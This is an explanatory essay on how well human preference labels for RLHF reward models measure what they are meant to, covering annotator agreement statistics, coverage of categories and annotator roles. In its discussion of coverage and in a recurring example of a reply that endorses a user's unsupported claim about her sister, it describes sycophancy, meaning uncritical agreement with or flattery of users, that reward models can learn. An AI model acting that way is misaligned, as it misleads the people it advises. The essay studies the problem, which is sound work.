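# Validity of human preference labels for reward models: annotator agreement and coverage of categories

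## Preference labels, reward models, and the difference between agreement and validity

Developers of large language models train them partly on human judgments of quality. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better as a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these labels to score any response. Its scores then guide the training of the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the language model learns to produce responses that score well, faults in the labels can cause faults in its behaviour. Dataset builders usually describe label quality by reporting agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label to the same item.

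In a hypothetical item, a user writes that her sister forgot her birthday and has never cared about her, and asks for help with a message ending all contact. Both responses open with sympathy. Response A then treats the decision as healthy and closes with a graceful draft, while response B includes a question about what else has happened between the sisters and a suggestion to call before doing anything final. All five annotators choose A because it delivers what the user asked for and reads better, so agreement is 100 percent. None of them noticed that response A relies on the user's claim that her sister has never cared about her, for which the only evidence is one forgotten birthday. If they had noticed, some of them might have chosen B.

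A category is a kind of merit or flaw that should affect an annotator's choice, such as factual error or uncritical agreement with the user. A shared miss occurs when all or nearly all annotators fail to notice a category, so they agree and are wrong together. The question is how far agreement on preference labels can show that annotators noticed everything that should have decided their choices, and how someone responsible for a dataset can find out what the annotators overlooked.

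### From a choice to a score

Public accounts of how companies collect preference labels are scarce. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of what outsiders know therefore still comes from an older paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save time, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, and every pair within the ranking became a comparison, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so a dataset's count of comparisons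 can greatly overstate the number of separate judgments behind it. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together during training.

Other teams show two responses and ask for a graded answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option, so annotators must favor one response. Developers generally reduce the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before they fit the reward model. The chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

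To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number for each prompt and response. The link between those numbers and the labels is a statistical model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

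P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Suppose partway through training, response A about the sister has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(-1)) is 0.73, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73 percent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

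When all five annotators make the same mistake, training pushes the scores further in the wrong direction than when one of the five avoids it. If four had chosen A and one B, the total penalty on this pair would be lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.39. Any wider gap would add more to the penalty on the dissenting label than it took off the other four. With all five labels for A, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, even past a difference of 3, where the predicted probability is already 0.95. The gap stops growing only when other pairs counteract it or training ends.

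Testing the reward model on fresh labels will not necessarily expose the problem. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the unseen annotators' choices, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators whose labels were in the training set. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people, but it provides no evidence about flaws that the unseen annotators would also overlook. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, includes the warning that when the same pool of people supplies the training labels and the evaluation, a good result does not show that their evaluations "capture what we really care about".

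Human labels now share this work with cheaper signals. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, or a checkable constraint, such as an instruction to write only in lowercase, a program can decide which response is better. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. AI-generated labels cover much of the rest. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert explains that human data was the only source of reliable feedback when RLHF began, but that this stopped being true as models improved. The summary of his book by its publisher, Manning, describes pipelines in which developers send hard or sensitive cases to humans and rely on AI for volume. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance in the latest models. If Manning's description is right, though, human labels are concentrated in cases with no automatic check, where a flaw that annotators overlook is least likely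 to be caught another way.

The same summary describes human labels as high in noise (random errors) and low in bias (errors in a consistent direction), and AI-generated labels as the reverse. This may well be true as a rough comparison, but it cannot be true for every category, because the five labels in the example about the sister have no noise and a serious bias.

### Reliability and validity

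Social scientists have long distinguished these two kinds of error. Jacobs and Wallach (*Measurement and Fairness*, 2019) brought the distinction into computer science, where they found that researchers tended to confuse what they wanted to measure with the number they had. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Their simplest illustration is height. Repeated readings with an unbiased ruler differ a little, but their average approaches the person's true height. If the person wears thick-soled shoes throughout, the readings may agree to the millimetre and all be too high, and taking more of them will not correct the error.

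Agreement between annotators is a form of reliability, tested by having different people label the same item. Another form is test-retest consistency, tested by having the same annotator label the same item again later. Random clicking between two responses would produce 50 percent agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6 percent agreement among the annotators who produced their training labels, and 77.3 percent in a separate group who did not. They had screened the training annotators partly for skill at spotting harmful outputs, while the separate group had passed no screening test. Ranking the two groups by agreement alone would put the unscreened group first, though the gap may have several causes and does not prove that this group was worse at spotting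 harmful outputs.

Collecting several labels per item helps when errors are particular to individual annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. But a majority vote cannot correct an error that most annotators share, and Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity. Test-retest consistency does not establish validity either. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Her answers may be perfectly stable over time and still not measure what the developers intended.

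Showing that a measure is valid takes more than one kind of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and stress that validity is a matter of degree. Four of these aspects are directly useful for preference labels. All four can be illustrated with an imaginary dataset in which annotators without medical training compare answers to questions about common medicines.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models acting as judges, defines content validity as capturing "all relevant aspects" of the underlying concept. The medicine labels fall short if annotators choose the clearer and friendlier answer without considering whether the stated dose is safe. Coverage, the extent to which labels reflect all the categories that matter for the intended use, is part of content validity. In a similar example from Jacobs and Wallach, income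 is related to a person's socioeconomic status, but a measure based on income alone leaves out wealth, education and occupation.

A test of convergent validity compares the labels with another measurement of the same thing. For example, pharmacists could label the same pairs of answers, and researchers could then closely read the pairs on which the pharmacists and annotators disagree. Jacobs and Wallach warn, however, that a match with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. A second group of untrained annotators working from the same instructions would be such a measure.

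Labels can also measure things they should not. If annotators usually prefer the longer of two answers about a medicine even when pharmacists find them equally good, the labels partly measure length, and their discriminant validity is in doubt. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from labels into models, and adds that these are easier to detect and reduce in training than some others.

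Predictive validity concerns outcomes outside the labels, such as whether people who read the preferred answers make fewer dosing mistakes than people who read the rejected ones. Jacobs and Wallach expressly separate this from a reward model's accuracy on new labels, although the two are easy to confuse. The 69.6 percent in the experiment with five groups of annotators measures how well more choices of the same kind were predicted. It would be just as high if readers of the preferred answers regularly took the wrong dose.

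### Three gaps in coverage

A category can be missing from preference labels because no pair in the dataset contains it, because the annotation form has no place for it, or because annotators see it but don't recognise it. These causes need very different remedies, but they can look alike in a finished dataset because the labels never seem to vary with the category.

Gaps in the data usually affect rare categories. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to check each output for a list of specific problems, and several of these occurred too rarely in their prompts to show statistically significant differences between models. Labels can also lack information about a common category. If both answers about a medicine contain the same wrong dose, the annotator has to choose between them on other grounds, and the reward model gets no information about doses from that pair. Someone who suspects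 such a gap needs new prompts, or pairs in which only one response has the flaw.

An annotation form can miss a type of flaw because none of its questions ask about it. The form that Ouyang and colleagues used had a rating of overall quality from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether the output contained invented facts, violent content or harmful advice. None asked about uncritical agreement with the user. At an earlier stage, annotators also judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers replaced that question with narrower ones because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. An annotator who notices an unlisted flaw can still rank the response lower. The preference label may then be right, but the form doesn't record the reason for it, so nobody can count afterwards how often that flaw decided a choice.

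More pairs and a longer form are not enough if annotators do not recognise the category when they see it. Lambert describes sycophancy, excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, as a bias that reflects issues within people and often falls outside the labelling criteria a developer would think to supply. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a related task. It compares lay and expert judgments of three kinds of behaviour in emotional support from language models (soothing, reframing and endorsing). Two experts coded each response, and a behaviour counted as present when both marked it. By majority vote, lay annotators detected 18 of 30 confirmed instances of endorsement (60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42 to 75 percent), compared with 86 percent for soothing. Gaps in the data or the form cannot explain the 12 misses, because the instances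 were in the material and the lay annotators were judging whether the behaviour was there.

Thirty instances are few, and they pool three related judgments across responses, so they are less independent than the interval assumes. The experts' verdict is also only a reference, and two experts can overlook the same thing. The reliability of lay annotators' ratings bears on the example about the sister. It was 0.08 for endorsement and 0.29 for soothing, where 1 is perfect. The annotators therefore did not all agree about endorsement, and a separate agreement figure for it would have been a warning. Preference labels do not usually come with such a figure. Annotators who only choose the better response can all agree because of its warmth and fluency, and their labels will not show that they never considered endorsement.

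## Deciding what the labels are supposed to measure

In the example about the sister, whether the five annotators who chose response A were wrong depends on what the developer wanted to measure. If the developer wanted to know which response people like better on a first reading, the five labels for A may be accurate, and the unsupported claim about the sister doesn't affect that. If the developer wanted to know which response gives sounder advice, the same labels may be mistaken. Because the labels look identical in both cases, anyone judging a dataset needs its target, a written statement of what the labels should measure, before asking what the annotators missed.

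### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers give annotators one of three roles, usually without saying which. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. The role affects what it means when annotators agree or all miss the same thing.

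Annotators may be asked to extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to read every pair. "Which best fits company policy?" is a question of this type. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Agreement among annotators suggests that they have learned a common standard, but not that it is the designers' standard. Comparing their labels with the designers' own answers would check this directly. If the annotators all miss a flaw that the designers would have counted, the labels are invalid. If the designers would have overlooked it too, the labels accurately reflect the designers' poor judgement. However, designers may want responses that are in fact harmless, whatever they themselves would have noticed. Coyne says annotators should then be people who can detect harm, and a flaw that the designers overlooked counts as a miss. Most developers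 would probably say they hold this position.

In the evidence role, labels can provide two very different kinds of evidence. One is evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is safe. Agreement has some value here because annotators who judge the same fact correctly should give the same answer, but they can also agree on a false one. If they do, the labels are invalid, whatever the annotators or designers think. Coyne recommends annotators with relevant expertise and, for questions about harm, a varied pool, since people outside a group may not foresee what will hurt its members.

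Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. If the community is split 60 to 40, labels that split 60 to 40 are correct, so Coyne advises against using agreement to validate them. If annotators overlook a flaw that most of the community would also overlook, their labels correctly report the community's first reaction, but not what it would think after noticing the flaw. Whether the oversight matters depends on which of these the labels are supposed to measure.

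Annotators with authority decide the answer to a question rather than report on it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. No annotator has this authority alone. It requires a random or representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", and designers who agree to follow the group's decisions. Agreement among the annotators then measures support for a decision. If the whole group overlooks something, its decision still stands, just as a law remains in force when the legislature overlooked one of its effects, but the oversight is a good reason to ask the group again. If the designers correct the labels themselves, they take back the authority they gave the group.

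Coyne considers it inconsistent to combine authority with extension, because selecting annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. His main recommendation is to split annotation into separate questions and choose a role for each. This costs more, and he leaves open how to weigh the answers when they are combined into a single score. It also helps with coverage, because developers have to name the categories before they can write separate questions.

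### What three projects told their annotators

Published instructions show that developers can set very different targets for their labels. Two of the best-known examples, from OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2022, and current practice may be quite different. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained those annotators.

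OpenAI researchers, who worked with contractors to produce the InstructGPT models, wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, which Coyne reads as a clear case of extension. They selected contractors partly for agreeing with them, and Coyne reports a "soft" rejection for applicants who agreed less than 75 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to find people who share a standard but a bad way to find flaws the researchers have overlooked, because an applicant who noticed one and chose accordingly would have had a lower agreement score.

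During the project, the researchers also changed which criteria took priority in a conflict, from helpfulness in the training labels to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The five annotators who gave the user her farewell message might therefore have been following the training rule correctly, though the same choice could have been an error under the evaluation rule. Coyne adds that a general instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own. He thinks the resulting mix of interpretations may partly explain why agreement is often low.

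Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their stated goal was to test training techniques, not to define the two words. Leaving the words undefined was reasonable for that purpose, but it means nobody can say which flaws an annotator should have noticed. The labels were then used well beyond the experiment, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 240 models trained with the dataset.

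A recent project at Meta has a much clearer target. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions, headed "Personal Opinion Only", tell annotators to disregard what the company or other people might value, and to avoid the influence of news articles and other sources of information. An annotator who followed them exactly would not look up the dose of a medicine. The labels can therefore show what these people preferred, but they are poor evidence that the preferred answers are accurate.

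Zhang and colleagues treated disagreement as something to study rather than a defect. They collected labels from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts so that others could examine how preferences vary. The annotators' backgrounds matter more for this target. The researchers wanted them to match the users of generative AI in each country, but they report that 69 percent of their Indian annotators were men, people over 55 struggled with the software, and everyone needed some English. They responded by recruiting a second round of annotators and creating subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all.

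Annotators who are clearly asked for their personal opinions can still judge only the responses they are shown. When the researchers sampled four responses per prompt in the usual way, an average of 15 percent of prompts had a response expressing traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. Asking the model to write responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

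### How much room written principles leave

Even a detailed statement of principles does not determine which response is better in every pair. Buyl and colleagues call the remaining room for judgment "alignment discretion". To measure it, they took 21 principles, such as being as helpful as possible, avoiding harm and not endorsing cruelty, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up rules for a chatbot with public input. For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which response better followed each principle, with the option of choosing neither.

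The answers place every pair in one of three groups. There is consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. In one conflict from the data, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One response asks whether the résumé is bad because he hasn't done the things he claims, and the other offers to help him fix the résumé. GPT-4o judged the offer more helpful and the question better for the common good. The human annotator preferred the question.

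The researchers applied the method to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Each of the 21 principles, taken alone, favored neither response in more than half of the pairs. When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, annotators most often chose the response favored by the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They usually chose against helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict, so the annotators were using their discretion.

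The most striking results concern pairs on which the principles agreed:

Arbitrariness = labels that go against the consensus / all labels on consensus pairs

The figure for human labels in the Anthropic data was 28.9 percent, compared with the 50 percent that tossing a coin would give. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4 percent for overall preference, 20.0 percent for helpfulness labels and 14.0 percent for safety labels.

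*Arbitrariness* is a harsh word for this. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) goes further and describes such labels as cases where annotators misread or ignored the principles. That cannot be right for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were told to use their own intuitions and were not working from these 21 principles. Some of them may have labelled carelessly or missed a flaw, and others may have had a good reason that isn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the principles, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The consensus is based on GPT-4o's judgments and clearly favours that model. When they used GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus in less than 1 percent of cases, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on the Anthropic data.

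Some indirect evidence suggests that the human departures from the consensus are not all random. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the Anthropic labels went against the consensus 21.8 and 22.9 percent of the time. Random slips should largely average out over thousands of labels, so these figures would probably be much lower if slips were the only cause. The reward models also make errors of their own, and nobody has measured how many of these disagreements those errors explain. Still, it seems likely that the models learned a pattern from the labels, either a mistake that annotators shared or a reason they shared for departing from the consensus.

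The method cannot reveal a category that no principle covers. None of the 21 principles concerns uncritical agreement with the user, and one favours obedience. If GPT-4o judged the pair about the sister, it would probably prefer response A on helpfulness and obedience. The pair would then count as a consensus, and the five labels for A would have an arbitrariness of zero, unless another principle, such as avoiding harm, favoured B. Low arbitrariness shows that labels follow the list of principles, but other evidence is needed to establish content validity, which depends on whether the list is complete.

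### Can a preference be wrong?

If the labels are supposed to measure only which response annotators liked, there seems to be no reason to search for missed categories. An annotator may click the wrong button, but she can hardly be mistaken about which response she liked. If five people liked response A better and labeled it that way, their labels are true and nothing is missing from them.

This objection fails where annotators extend the designers' judgement or supply evidence about facts, because their own preferences are not the target. An annotator's sincere preference would not justify a label about a dangerous dose, for example. The objection is much stronger when the target is people's preferences, and there is evidence that developers are too quick to treat those preferences as errors. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two preference datasets in which more than 30 percent of examples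 contained disagreement, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these. They argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation as an end in itself.

But even people who take this view do not accept every recorded choice. Xu and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as a misread instruction. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. They removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests during training. An annotator who chose the joke might honestly have liked it best, so removing people for such choices makes sense only if the labels are meant to record the preferences of people who understood what they were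 comparing.

The same condition supports a reply to the objection. An annotator's preference depends partly on what she has noticed, so a researcher can show her the flaw and ask again. Suppose a researcher tells the five annotators that response A relies on an unsupported claim. An annotator who switches to B has rejected her earlier choice by her own standard, without an expert overruling her. One who stays with A has decided that the flaw matters less than other things, and her label is kept. If three switch and two stay, the share for A falls from 100 to 40 percent, and the score difference that best fits the five labels is about -0.41, in favour of B.

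This reply is partly convincing, but it leaves a lot up to whoever chooses what to show the annotators. If another researcher pointed out that response B second-guesses a woman who asked for a message, and that a phone call might expose her to more hurt, some of the three might switch back. People also change their answers just because a researcher has drawn attention to something, and there is always more to show them. A developer who controls these prompts can steer the result and still present it as the annotators' own preference. Coyne uses the term *misattribution* for public accounts that do not match how a project used its annotators, and warns that such accounts can make designers seem less responsible than they are.

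The notes should cover both responses, and their writers should not know which one the annotators chose. A comparison group can receive notes about trivial details. If 60 percent of annotators switch after a note about the sister and 10 percent switch after a trivial one, the flaw probably accounts for about 50 percentage points. The developer should keep both the original and the revised labels. Someone still has to decide which flaws are worth showing, and it is better to name that person before the labels arrive.

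### A specification for an example dataset

The following specification is for an imaginary dataset of pairs like the one about the sister, and the numbers are illustrative. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the population and recruiting by quotas, as survey researchers do. The separate questions follow Coyne's advice.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The labels will train a reward model for an assistant that adults ask for advice about family and friends. |
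| Target | The main label records which response people in the population would rather receive once they have noticed the merits and flaws listed below. It is evidence about their preferences. |
| Population | Adults in the United Kingdom who have asked an AI assistant for personal advice in the past year. Recruiters set quotas for age, gender, region and education, and publish any shortfall above five percentage points. |
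| Main question | "If you had written this message, which response would you rather have received?" Annotators may answer that they have no preference. |
| Categories | Annotators answer a separate question about each response for: false statements; claims about other people that the message does not support; advice that is hard to undo; overlooked signs of danger; failure to do what the user asked; and an unkind tone. |
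| Reference answers | Two counsellors independently judge the second, third and fourth categories on a sample of pairs. An annotator misses a category if she answers no where both counsellors answered yes. |
| Mistaken preferences | A missed category does not by itself make the main label wrong. The label counts as mistaken if the annotator changes it after reading notes on both responses. |
| Use of agreement | Low agreement on a category leads to a review of the question and the training. A split on the main question stays in the data, and nobody loses work for dissenting. |
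| Who may add categories | Annotators, users, counsellors and developers may all propose one. A panel of three users, two counsellors and one developer decides by majority, and the developer has no veto. The panel publishes its reasons, approves the notes that annotators see, and orders new labels for 200 existing pairs whenever it adds a category. |

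## Calculating agreement and reading the result

In the family advice dataset, annotators choose between responses and also answer yes-or-no questions about individual flaws. The same percentage agreement can mean very different things for these two kinds of label. Annotators will probably choose each side of a pair about half the time, so agreement well above 50 percent takes some shared judgment. Overlooked signs of danger, however, may occur in only a few responses in a hundred, and two annotators who answer no every time without reading anything will agree on every response.

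### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the number of items that two annotators label alike, divided by the number they both label. With more annotators, researchers usually average it over every pair. If four of five annotators choose response A, only six of the ten pairs match, so agreement on that item is 60 percent even though 80 percent of the annotators chose A.

Some matches happen by luck. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

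kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, explains that expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the annotators agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

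Suppose each of two annotators chooses the left response half the time. By chance, they would both choose left on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both choose right on another 0.25, so expected agreement is 0.5. If p is the observed agreement, then:

kappa = (p - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 2p - 1

If annotators choose left and right equally often, expected agreement is 0.50, and 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Showing the two responses in random order should produce roughly this balance. For a simple choice between two responses, kappa is therefore the percentage on a different scale and adds no information. A tie option changes the expected agreement. If annotators choose left 45 percent of the time, right 45 percent and a tie 10 percent, it falls to 0.415, and the same 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.66.

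Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators who both label every item. Preference datasets are rarely like this, because hundreds of people may each label a small share. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators, gaps in the data and graded answers. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale with squared distances, a disagreement between "A much better" and "A slightly better" counts as 1, while one between "A much better" and "B much better" counts as 16.

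For two annotators with complete data, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. Kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the labels of both. Suppose one annotator flags 10 of 100 responses for an unkind tone, and the other flags the same 10 and 20 more. They agree on 80 responses, which gives a kappa of 0.41 and an alpha of 0.38. The gap between the coefficients matters much less than the threefold difference in how many responses the annotators flag. They are probably applying different standards of unkindness.

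### When a flaw is rare

Now suppose two annotators check 100 responses for overlooked signs of danger, with these results:

| | Second annotator flags it | Second annotator passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags it | 1 | 2 |
| First annotator passes it | 2 | 95 |

The two annotators agree on 96 of the 100 responses. Each flags 3 responses, so expected agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.96 - 0.9418) / (1 - 0.9418), or about 0.31. Kappa is low because two people who each flagged three responses at random would agree on about 94 of the 100.

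Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 for cases like this, where agreement is high and kappa is low. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two possible labels, expected agreement is 2q(1 - q), where q is the average share of responses that the annotators flag. Here q is 0.03, so expected agreement is 0.058 and AC1 is about 0.96. In effect, the formula assumes that annotators rarely guess when nearly all their answers are the same. This is reasonable if they read carefully and the flaw really is rare, but AC1 is much too high if they answer no because they aren't looking for the flaw. The table would look the same in both cases.

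Agreement on positive cases is a simpler figure, and more informative for someone who cares about the flaw. The annotators raised six flags in total, and only the two on the response they both flagged match, so this agreement is 2/6, or 33 percent. None of these figures depends on how many of the 95 responses that both annotators passed actually overlook a sign of danger.

| Measure | When it fits | Result in the example |
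|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Choices that split about evenly, and as a plain description of any labels | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who label all the same items | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many annotators, missing labels or graded answers | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Lopsided labels, if the developer also reports agreement on positive cases | 0.96 |
| Agreement on positive cases | Checking whether annotators find the same instances of a rare flaw | 33% |

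Kappa is also unstable here. It would rise to 0.48 if the annotators had both flagged one more of the responses they both passed, and fall to -0.02 if they had both passed the one response they both flagged. Agreement would stay at 96 percent either way. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient. For this table the interval would be very wide, and narrowing it much would require more responses that contain the flaw.

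*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants know when to act on a preference that a user has mentioned before. Two annotators checked 400 situations written for the test, and both judged the user's preference to be still valid in all 400. Observed and expected agreement are therefore both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. The 400 answers may well be correct, but they provide no evidence that either annotator could have recognised an invalid preference, because neither reported one.

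The same annotators judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One said no three times and the other said no six times, but never about the same situation. They agreed on 97.75 percent of the situations, with a kappa of -0.010. AC1 would be about 0.98, and agreement on negative answers is zero. Reporting only the percentage or AC1 would hide that the two annotators never identified the same problem.

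### Agreement in published preference datasets

Agreement in early preference datasets was fairly low compared with other annotation work. Annotators agreed 72 percent of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang and colleagues' training annotators agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Both figures are near the top of the usual range, which *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts at 60 to 75 percent. If the two responses are equally likely to be chosen, that range corresponds to kappas from 0.20 to 0.50.

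The TaP method generates preference data automatically from a list of 724 university subjects. To check its AI-generated labels, Jin and colleagues recruited three PhD students to label 300 pairs of responses in Chinese, with ties allowed. The students agreed with each other on 76.67 to 80.00 percent of pairs. Six language models agreed with individual students on 74.25 to 90.33 percent, and with one another on 89.60 to 95.99 percent.

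Three students are too few to support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. One student matched the models 83 to 90 percent of the time and another only 74 to 80 percent, so the quality of the AI labels depends a lot on which student is the reference. All three had research interests in computer science and could hardly have checked answers across 724 subjects. If the students and the models both favoured answers that looked clear and complete, agreement would be high whether or not the answers were right. The models' very high agreement with one another could come from low random error, similar training, or both.

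Clearer instructions can raise agreement among annotators. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models for systems that handle images and text, and used three expert annotators for each example. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what these meant for images, reasoning and knowledge. Unanimous judgments about whether a response was correct rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the rate of what the researchers call "non-disagreement" in comparisons between two responses rose from 63 to 75 percent.

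This is good evidence that the experts applied the revised instructions more uniformly, but weaker evidence that their labels became more accurate. Agreement could rise because an instruction to look for omissions makes annotators notice flaws they had overlooked, or because an instruction to concentrate on major errors makes them stop reporting flaws they had noticed. It makes sense to ignore an unidentifiable liquid, but if annotators comparing answers about medicines ignored small differences in numbers, agreement might rise while the labels got worse.

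Published agreement figures are also hard to compare. Unanimity among three people is a stricter standard than agreement between two. When three annotators split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still matches, so 61 percent unanimity is equivalent to 74 percent pairwise agreement, and 75 percent unanimity to 83 percent. Agreement also depends on what is counted. The annotators in PairPref marked which of four replies to each request were acceptable. They agreed 87.72 percent of the time when counted reply by reply, but chose exactly the same set of replies for only 62.0 percent of requests.

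The difficulty of the pairs may matter even more. If annotators agree on 95 percent of pairs with an obvious difference and 60 percent of close ones, agreement on a dataset split evenly between the two is 77.5 percent. A developer who drops the close pairs raises this to 95 percent without any change in the annotators. The responses in TaP came from 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many of the pairs may have been easy. An agreement figure is of limited use unless the developer explains how the pairs were chosen.

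### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial". These words come from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, proposed a stricter convention. He advised researchers to require at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

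James notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds. Critics cited by James find them too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a result with a replication of the same annotation. A review of 591 language datasets, which James also cites, found many papers that reported a coefficient without considering how lopsided the labels were or how many items it was based on. Both omissions matter a lot when the flaw being labeled is rare. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement on the answers about overlooked danger is fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1.

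Labels can also pass an agreement threshold without the annotators getting any better. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong answer on a random 20 percent of pairs. Two annotators then agree 68 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36, rated fair. If each label is the majority vote of three such annotators, random error falls to 10.4 percent. Because of this reduction alone, two separate panels of three agree 81 percent of the time, and kappa rises to 0.63, rated substantial.

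The more basic problem is that every coefficient here is calculated from the annotators' labels alone, without comparing them to correct answers. Annotators who always chose the worse response would have the same kappa as annotators who always chose the better one, so meeting a threshold, however high, does not show that the labels are valid. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, by encouraging superficial judgments.

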